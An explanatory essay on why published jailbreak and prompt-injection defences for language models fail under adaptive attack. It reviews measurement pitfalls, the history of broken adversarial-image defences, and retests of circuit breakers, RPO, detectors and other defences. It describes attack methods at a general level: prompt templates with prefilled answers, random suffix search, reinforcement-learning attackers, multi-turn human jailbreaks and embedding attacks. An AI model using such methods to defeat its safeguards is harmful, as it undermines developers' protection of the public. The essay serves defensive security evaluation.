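# Why jailbreak defences keep being broken by new attacks

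## What is a jailbreak defence, and what does it mean to break one?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak defence is a measure meant to prevent this. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests (safety training), give it standing instructions, and use other models to screen its inputs and outputs. Researchers often publish defences with test results in which almost no attack succeeds, and then other researchers get past them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original papers. How bad that is depends on what "success" and "broken" mean, and people in the field use both words loosely.

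Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the definition in a form that researchers can test. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, and applies some transformation T to it, such as a rewording, a fictional frame or a translation. The model's response is R = M(T(P)). A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether R fulfils the original request P. The judge uses P because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition. Judging against P also avoids counting an attack as successful when the response fits the disguised prompt but gives the attacker nothing useful.

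Prompt injection is a different threat, though people often use the two names interchangeably, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, which works against the designer's intentions, from a prompt injection, which works against the user's. A jailbreak typically produces dangerous content, while an injection may leak private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails. The same search methods work against both, so evidence about injection defences bears on jailbreak defences, but a success rate measured on one doesn't transfer to the other.

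### Where a defence can sit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen more dangerous. The request passes through five stages at which a defence can act, and Xu and colleagues sort defences by these stages.

A user's message may first pass through a pre-filter, a classifier or set of rules that can block it before the model sees it. If the message gets through, the model reads it together with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. A defence at this stage is just a few more sentences of instruction. It is very easy to add, but the model has to weigh it against whatever the user has written.

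The next kind of defence changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Safety training does this, and so do seven of the twenty defences that Xu and colleagues catalogued, their largest single group. Developers must do this work before they deploy a model and repeat it for every new one.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a defence can act during generation. Some methods make safe continuations more likely, and others monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a lightweight probe of the second type on all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines both the user's messages and the model's replies. Together, the probe and classifier add about 1% to the computation required. Finally, a post-filter can check the finished answer and block or rewrite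 it. An answer is harder to disguise than a request because it has to be useful to the attacker.

Commercial systems combine these defences. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The last two fall outside the five stages because access controls limit who can use a capability and offline monitoring checks for misuse afterwards. Someone who defeats one layer in a laboratory has therefore not necessarily defeated a product that contains it. However, Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors used together.

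### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If testers try an attack on 100 requests and the judge finds 7 harmful answers, the rate is 7%. The rate depends on the requests, the attack, the number of tries and the judge, as well as on the model and the defence.

Some of the requests used in these tests aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, including a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. If the example used prompts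 like these, some of its 7 "harmful" answers could be harmless.

One attack may succeed against a defence 7% of the time and another 90%. The success rate also depends on the number of tries, which is easier to overlook. Models usually answer with some randomness, so an attacker can send the same prompt again and hope for a different reply. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published study in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and a rival scored 31% with a single try. The study concluded that the first method was more effective, but the scores don't establish that, because the methods had different numbers of tries.

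They also ran the 160 prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, with no jailbreak. Fifty tries per prompt at a high randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%, compared with 31% for the earlier evaluation's single try. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that in mid-2026 every model tested refused almost all of its chemical and explosives requests when testers asked plainly. But repeated tries still make a success more likely against any model whose chance of complying isn't zero.

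The measured success rate also depends on the judge's errors. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average, h·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has h = 90% and f = 30% on the first system, and h = 76% and f = 16% on the second, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and the whole gap comes from the judge's errors.

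Real judges make errors of this size. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 attempts. They agreed in 89% of cases, but the judge missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. If those error rates held everywhere, the measured rate would be about 39% when the true rate was 50%, but roughly 7% when the true rate was 7%, because at that level the missed jailbreaks and false flags nearly cancel.

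### The filter that blocks everything

Xu and colleagues isolate what a defence contributes by defining a defence success rate, which is the fraction by which the defence reduces the attack success rate. A fall from 70% to 7% gives 0.9. A value of 0 means the defence has no effect, and 1 means it stops every attack that used to work.

A filter that blocks every message scores a perfect 1 but is useless, since nobody can get an answer. This problem, the refusal of harmless requests by a model or its safeguards, is called over-refusal. Attack success rates don't measure it, so testers have to measure separately how the system handles ordinary users' requests. Xu and colleagues do this by comparing performance on harmless tasks with and without the defence.

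Developers deliberately accept some over-refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a harmful request needs more disguise to look safe. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users complained. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the over-refusal rate is reported with it.

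### What the attacker has and knows

Every test assumes a threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can observe its internal states, so a program can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Nasr and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the attacker also receives the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, but they can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on the chatbot.

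A second distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack predates the defence and is run against it unchanged, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. An attack can use a lot of computation without being adaptive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box method from 2023, searches for a short string to add to a request. Finding a 20-token string takes about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each). Nasr and colleagues still reject off-the-shelf runs of this method as a test of robustness, because the search hasn't been adjusted to the defence.

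Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows a system's design. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. For a jailbreak defence, this means assuming that the attacker knows which filters exist and how they operate. The assumption is reasonable because designs leak, researchers publish them, and patient attackers can infer a good deal from which prompts get through. One of the twelve defences, a safeguard against prompt injection, runs the model a second time on a dummy task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of the design and in 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped only a little.

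Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. A developer might reasonably object that they test only whether a defence can withstand attack at all, while a company with a product to protect also cares how expensive the defence is to break. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance is probably not achievable for now. It aims instead to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. A defence can fail Nasr and colleagues' test and still meet that goal.

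### Three meanings of "broken"

A defence is broken in the weakest sense, or *breached*, once someone has obtained a single harmful answer. Nearly every defence is broken by this standard. According to the same Anthropic statement, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that work in specific circumstances.

A breach can still have large consequences. Days after the release of Fable 5, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic, unable to check nationalities, suspended it for everyone until July 1. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique had only reached into the safety margin. The think tank CNAS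 (2026) described the severity as contested. Anthropic had an interest in the breach being seen as minor, but it was right to compare the model with others, because a breach matters less when the attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere. The company's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a rating of zero to any jailbreak that adds no capability. Otherwise, the rating depends on how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find the technique.

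In a stronger sense, a defence is broken when someone finds a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares such techniques to master keys, which an attacker can reuse with little further work. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 combinations of known techniques at random and had an expert assemble 500 more. In July 2026 the random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these attacks adapted to the target's replies, so the zeros are evidence that those two models resist low-effort attacks,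 but a determined search might still find a universal jailbreak.

In the most damaging sense, a defence is *nullified* when it adds nothing against an attacker who has adapted to it, so its defence success rate against that attacker is about 0. Nasr and colleagues concluded this about defences that rely on prompts, because they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. A high attack success rate isn't enough to show that a defence is nullified. If an adapted attack succeeds 95% of the time, we also need to know how often it succeeds on the undefended model, and how much effort it takes in each case. An attacker might reach 95% with one try on the undefended model and a thousand on the defended one, in which case the defence has made the attack a thousand times as laborious.

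A defence can be broken in one of these senses but not another. A classifier that has let through a few harmful answers may have no known universal jailbreak. A product whose system prompt has been nullified may also have none, because another layer blocks the attacks. And a detector that fails against attackers who adapt to it can still stop people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet, which is why Nasr and colleagues, after defeating four detectors, still consider them worth having.

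## Did the same thing happen before language models?

Yes, it happened with image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. From about 2013, researchers tried to protect these models from inputs designed to fool them. Three reviews between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 of these defences, and the reviewers got past 30, at least partly. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, worked on all three reviews, so the recent attacks on jailbreak defences continue an older line of research.

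An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it, for example labelling a horse as a truck. Most research used a small, precisely defined version of the problem, with images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. The attacker may typically change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Defenders report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. High robust accuracy is good for the defender, unlike a high attack success rate.

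The usual attack, projected gradient descent, needs white-box access. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient shows, for each colour value, whether a slight increase would make the answer more or less wrong. The attacker's program nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change larger than 8 back to 8, and repeats. The attack works only if the gradient points in a useful direction.

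### Detectors that missed

By 2017 many researchers had switched from trying to label adversarial images correctly to trying to detect and reject them, much as classifier safeguards now try to catch jailbreaks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters.

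Six of the ten detectors did much worse than in their original tests, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because those tests had used weak attacks. One detector, a network that takes the classifier's internal activity as input, caught 99% of the images produced by simple attacks. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then optimised images to fool the classifier and the detector together, and the detector failed completely.

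Another detection method relied on a quirk of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The border pixels in MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the method detected the faint marks that attacks left there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, it found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, it would have looked fairly strong. Instead, they worked out why the attack had failed, rewrote the objective so that an image had to fool many randomised copies of the classifier at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger, though still invisible,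 and they called the detector the only defence that was "not completely broken".

Combining detectors didn't help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that they weren't significantly harder to beat than their individual parts.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly. All seven failed because they made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier any less sensitive to small changes.

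One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how this works. The defence converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros before the classifier sees it. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight rise in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, but crossing a threshold turns a zero into a one. The gradient of this encoding is zero or undefined, so an attacker can't use ordinary gradient descent. The paper introducing the defence tested it with a special attack built for the encoded images, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy.

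But the adversarial images still existed, and the attacker only needed another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues used the real staircase to compute the classifier's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Each step went in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the errors mattered little. Accuracy fell to 0%, the same as with no defence.

Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. One resized and padded each image at random, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack over many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Still other defences passed the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large. Attackers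 could usually get past these by approximating the chain.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is a defence that resists white-box attacks *better* than black-box attacks, which is suspicious because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The thermometer encoding paper contains such a result. With the encoding and extra training combined, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but only 67% on images made to attack another model. Athalye and colleagues later reduced this version's accuracy to 30%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a defence without the five signs as sound, although the signs don't cover every case.

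### Adaptive testing didn't fix it

The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and they increasingly did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all had been tested adaptively.

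Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Researchers had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit their own. k-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes a network's output jump around under tiny changes to the input, which ruins the gradient. The paper claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for its best version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nudges of each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

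Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the fact that they broke all of them isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. The figure of seven out of nine from ICLR 2018 is better evidence of that, because it covers every defence of its type at the conference. The 2020 review is more useful for understanding why defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated because someone has to work out where each defence is weak. People who propose a defence have little incentive to search thoroughly for its weaknesses.

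### The exception: adversarial training

The two ICLR 2018 defences that survived both trained the classifier on adversarial images. The more important one comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as moving each colour value by up to 8. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on the changed images. In practice, each round of training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of projected gradient descent against the current network to produce changed images, then trained the network to label them correctly.

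This only works if the inner attack is strong. When Mądry and colleagues used a one-step attack with the same limit on changes, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that attack produced but had no resistance to the multi-step one. To check that the multi-step attack was strong enough, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached very similar losses each time, which suggests that gradient methods would rarely find images with much higher loss.

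Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues couldn't show that the defence was weaker than claimed, but by their own figures the network still misclassified more than half the images under attack. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which was 95.2% with normal training, and needed a much larger network than ordinary classification does.

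The protection also covers only the changes in S. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could make changes slightly larger than those used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

Defences have improved slowly since then. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same group of attacks, to stop authors from overestimating their own defences. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack from 71% to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best entry at 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images, where the best undefended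 classifier reaches 99.5%. All 98 entries on that list date from 2018 to 2024, so either progress or interest has since stalled. The gain is about 30 percentage points in seven years, on tiny pictures and against changes that people can't see.

Part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people correctly label only about 90% of the attacked images, because some attacks change an image enough that the old label no longer fits. Their projections for larger models and datasets also level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times the computation used to train their best model. Scale may help even less with language models. Studies summarised in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

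### Are jailbreaks a harder problem?

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made the problems of adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. The adversarial training formula helps show why. It needs a set of permitted changes S, a loss L that measures failure, and an attack strong enough to carry out the inner maximisation, and jailbreak researchers have trouble with all three.

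**The input space.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker may change each by at most 8. That allows a vast number of images, but a defender can state exactly which ones the defence should withstand. A jailbreak can be any text, spread over any number of turns, and an attacker who holds the weights can also retrain the model. Researchers had a reason to limit the changes to images, because replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack on a classifier. Jailbreak prompts have no such natural limit, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was.

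A computer can score an attack on a classifier by counting wrong labels, but harmfulness has no formal definition, so jailbreak tests depend on a fallible judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could guarantee itself a perfect score by using that judge as its filter. Automated attacks can't optimise harmfulness directly, so they optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help.

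For images, automated attacks beat humans and consistently found something close to the worst case. Text is made of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between one and the next, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. Rando and colleagues say that people still found better jailbreaks than programs did, but they rely on a 2024 study that is now out of date. Timm and colleagues showed that by July 2026, automatically trying random combinations of known techniques was enough to jailbreak some leading models. They found no successful jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but without a reliable way to search for the worst case, nobody can tell how many remain to be found. The lack of such a search also limits adversarial training for language models, which developers have mostly had to base on attacks they already know.

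Evaluation has also become harder because companies change their models and filters without announcing it, so researchers often can't repeat an earlier test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues discuss several reasonable objections to this pessimism. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop, because a model only has to avoid giving certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to keep using every label correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This is a fair reply when the knowledge comes in pieces, but the objection still has some force. A harmful answer is often recognisable as harmful, while a wrong label looks just like a right one, so a chatbot's defenders can also catch an attack by checking what the model wrote.

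Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see barely any improvement in the worst case. Much of the disagreement is about which of the two cases matters. Athalye and colleagues held that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first is no more robust. Most of the image defences failed by that standard. A company like Anthropic, which aims to make jailbreaks take more effort, would care about the extra nine seconds, but the three reviews were not designed to measure that delay.

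## How often have published jailbreak defences been broken?

When researchers have retested published jailbreak defences with attacks chosen to break them, the defences have usually failed. Attack success rates have sometimes risen from near zero to well over 50%. But the researchers also chose which defences to attack, so their results are better evidence of how defences fail than of what proportion would fail.

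### Safety-trained models in 2024

The most common defence is safety training, and in 2024 Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude models had a reputation for resisting jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tried 50 harmful requests on these and other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reached a 100% success rate on every model. The best earlier attacks had succeeded 30% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 61% on Claude 2.0, although those figures come from different sets of requests and sometimes different judges.

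Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a prompt template for each model and reused it for all 50 requests. If they could see a model's next-token probabilities, they also ran a program that made random changes to a short string added to the prompt and kept those that made the model more likely to agree, for up to 10,000 steps. This search needs no gradients, so it worked on some commercial models as well as open ones. Probabilities weren't available for the Claude models, so for most of them the researchers used a feature of Anthropic's developer interface that let customers write the first words of the model's answer. Ordinary chat windows offer neither kind of access.

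One of the targets, R2D2, was a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a defence, using attacks from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box search for strings to add to a prompt. The best earlier attack success rate against it was 61%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% by switching to a style of template that the training hadn't covered. Training on a single attack had already failed in much the same way for image models.

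All of these models are now out of date. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up well in Timm and colleagues' tests in 2026. But those tests used attacks that weren't tuned to each model, unlike Andriushchenko and colleagues' templates, so the two results don't show how much safety training has improved against an attacker who adapts.

### Circuit breakers and human attackers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence in which developers retrain the model so that internal states that used to lead to a harmful answer lead to gibberish instead. The defence doesn't need to recognise the attack. In one check, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared the model's internal states with and without the defence. The states diverged sharply, starting at the tenth layer, while the model was still reading that opening.

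In their first results, the designers reported a 0% success rate for each of at least six attacks that used ordinary text against Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan that uses the same technique. They reported 7.9% for an attack on the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. An attacker who has the weights can change these numbers directly instead of writing text.

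Schwinn and Geisler used this kind of attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). According to Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the pair made only three changes to the embedding attack from the original evaluation and succeeded 100% of the time on both models the designers had released. The retrained models could therefore still produce harmful answers, but the result didn't show that anyone could get those answers by typing, since an arbitrary embedding needn't correspond to any word.

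People soon broke such defences by typing into a chat window. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence. Two used circuit breakers and Cygnet. The third used latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave safely while its internal states are disturbed, and the fourth used DERTA, which trains it to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer. The red teamers worked on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's work.

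| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (designers' figure) | 70.4% |

The middle column counts a request as jailbroken if any of the six automated attacks succeeded. Two of those attacks had access to the model's weights, which the human attackers didn't. But the humans could hold a conversation, while each automated attack was limited to a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Successful human jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

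Li and colleagues warn that the table is not a fair comparison of human and automated attacks, because the two had different limits on time, computation and number of turns. The Cygnet figures are even less comparable, since the system prompts may have differed. DERTA's designers had reported a low attack success rate, but six off-the-shelf automated attacks together succeeded on two thirds of the requests.

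The ranking of the defences also changed with the attacker. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the ordinary circuit breakers did, but human red teamers broke it more often. Success rates under automated attack were therefore a poor guide to which defence would do better against people, even when the two defences were closely related.

Li and colleagues compared the four defences with one another, not with ordinary Llama 3, so their table doesn't show how much each defence contributed. The red teamers' comments give a rough idea. One thought latent adversarial training made the model only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another called the resulting model stronger than most they had worked with. Several complained about over-refusal. The model with circuit breakers could produce gibberish when a harmless question contained a medical word. One tester wouldn't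 have wanted to use any of these models.

The same team also attacked an "unlearning" defence, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that jailbreaks cannot retrieve it. The red teamers had no training in biosecurity and spent 240 hours on 43 questions about it. The share of questions they recovered answers to was 25.6 percentage points higher than the share for all six automated attacks combined. The knowledge was still in the model, though it was harder to extract than the answers to the HarmBench requests.

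In 2024, automated attacks rarely got past circuit breakers, while people did so half the time. Automated attacks caught up within about a year, when Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model that wrote ordinary text and succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried.

### Twelve defences in one study

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. It is the broadest retest of language-model defences described here, but only two of the twelve it tested, circuit breakers and RPO, were built to stop jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection.

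The twelve defences fall into four families. In the first, the developer changes the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses optimisation to find a system prompt that blocks known attacks. In the second, which includes circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, the developer retrains the model on examples of attacks. The third is separate detectors, namely Protect AI's, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The fourth relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the model doesn't repeat it, while MELON uses the hidden dummy task described earlier.

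For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Against circuit breakers, RPO, StruQ and Data Sentinel, they used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. A language model without safety training generated an attack, received the target's reply and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions per test case, or 160 attempts, and training adjusted its weights along the way. The researchers also gave it the section of each defence's paper explaining the defence. For circuit breakers and RPO, the score depended partly on the probabilities the target model assigned to its outputs, so the attack needed more access than a chat window provides.

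They used an evolutionary search against the other eight. One language model rewrote the most promising attacks so far and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. They ran these tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The team used a gradient attack only once, on RPO, because they consider such methods unreliable for text.

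In the table below, the earlier figure for RPO, circuit breakers, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel comes from the designers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues measured both figures for the remaining AgentDojo defences, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. For those defences, the earlier figure is the result against the benchmark's fixed attack. StruQ has no single earlier figure.

| Defence | Meant to stop | Main attack | Earlier or fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
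|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt injection | Search | 21% | 95% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Search | 2% | 96% |
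| Protect AI | Prompt injection | Search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Near 0% | Over 80% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Search | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues caution that the figures aren't comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test as closely as they could. PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% come from different tasks with different definitions of success, so PIGuard isn't necessarily the better defence. Data Sentinel's figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not a success rate in the usual sense. The attack bypassed that defence every time.

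On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor, so these defences did almost nothing even against an attack that didn't try to get round them. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate with every defence and with none. Anyone who tested a new defence only on that model and with only that attack could therefore have reported a perfect result even if the defence did nothing.

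The search attack succeeded on 75% of the tasks with an undefended GPT-5 Mini. The rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so each defence prevented about a third of the successes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add nothing, which fits their results on Gemini but not those on GPT-5 Mini. They expect a bigger budget to raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too, and the search results varied a lot from run to run, so the difference may not last. All twelve defences were broken, but in these tests not all of them were useless on every model.

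These tests also show roughly how much work each defence adds for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence, 14 with either Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore raised the number of queries about three and a half times, but 46 is still very few. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

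### The human competition

Over 500 people entered a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside the automated tests, with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants planted text where the simulated assistant would find it, then watched the assistant's reasoning and actions. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, for example, and 69 on MELON. All the challenges involved prompt injection, so the competition provides no direct evidence about jailbreaks.

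People and the search program both attempted a selected subset of 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded on 69% of them and the people collectively on 100%. However, a combination counted as beaten if any one of several hundred entrants succeeded, while the program had a single run at each. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly ahead of the program, and the other two did worse than it. The collective result is the relevant one for a product that anyone can attack, but it doesn't establish that a typical skilled person outperforms the program.

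With MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. On a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons at length before acting, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4%, which greatly increases the work an attacker has to do. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without. These figures combine submissions from experts, beginners and people who submitted attempts in bulk, so they are only a rough guide to effort. Still, they show that a defence can be breached in every contest even when nearly all attempts fail.

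### Detectors that read the model's internal states

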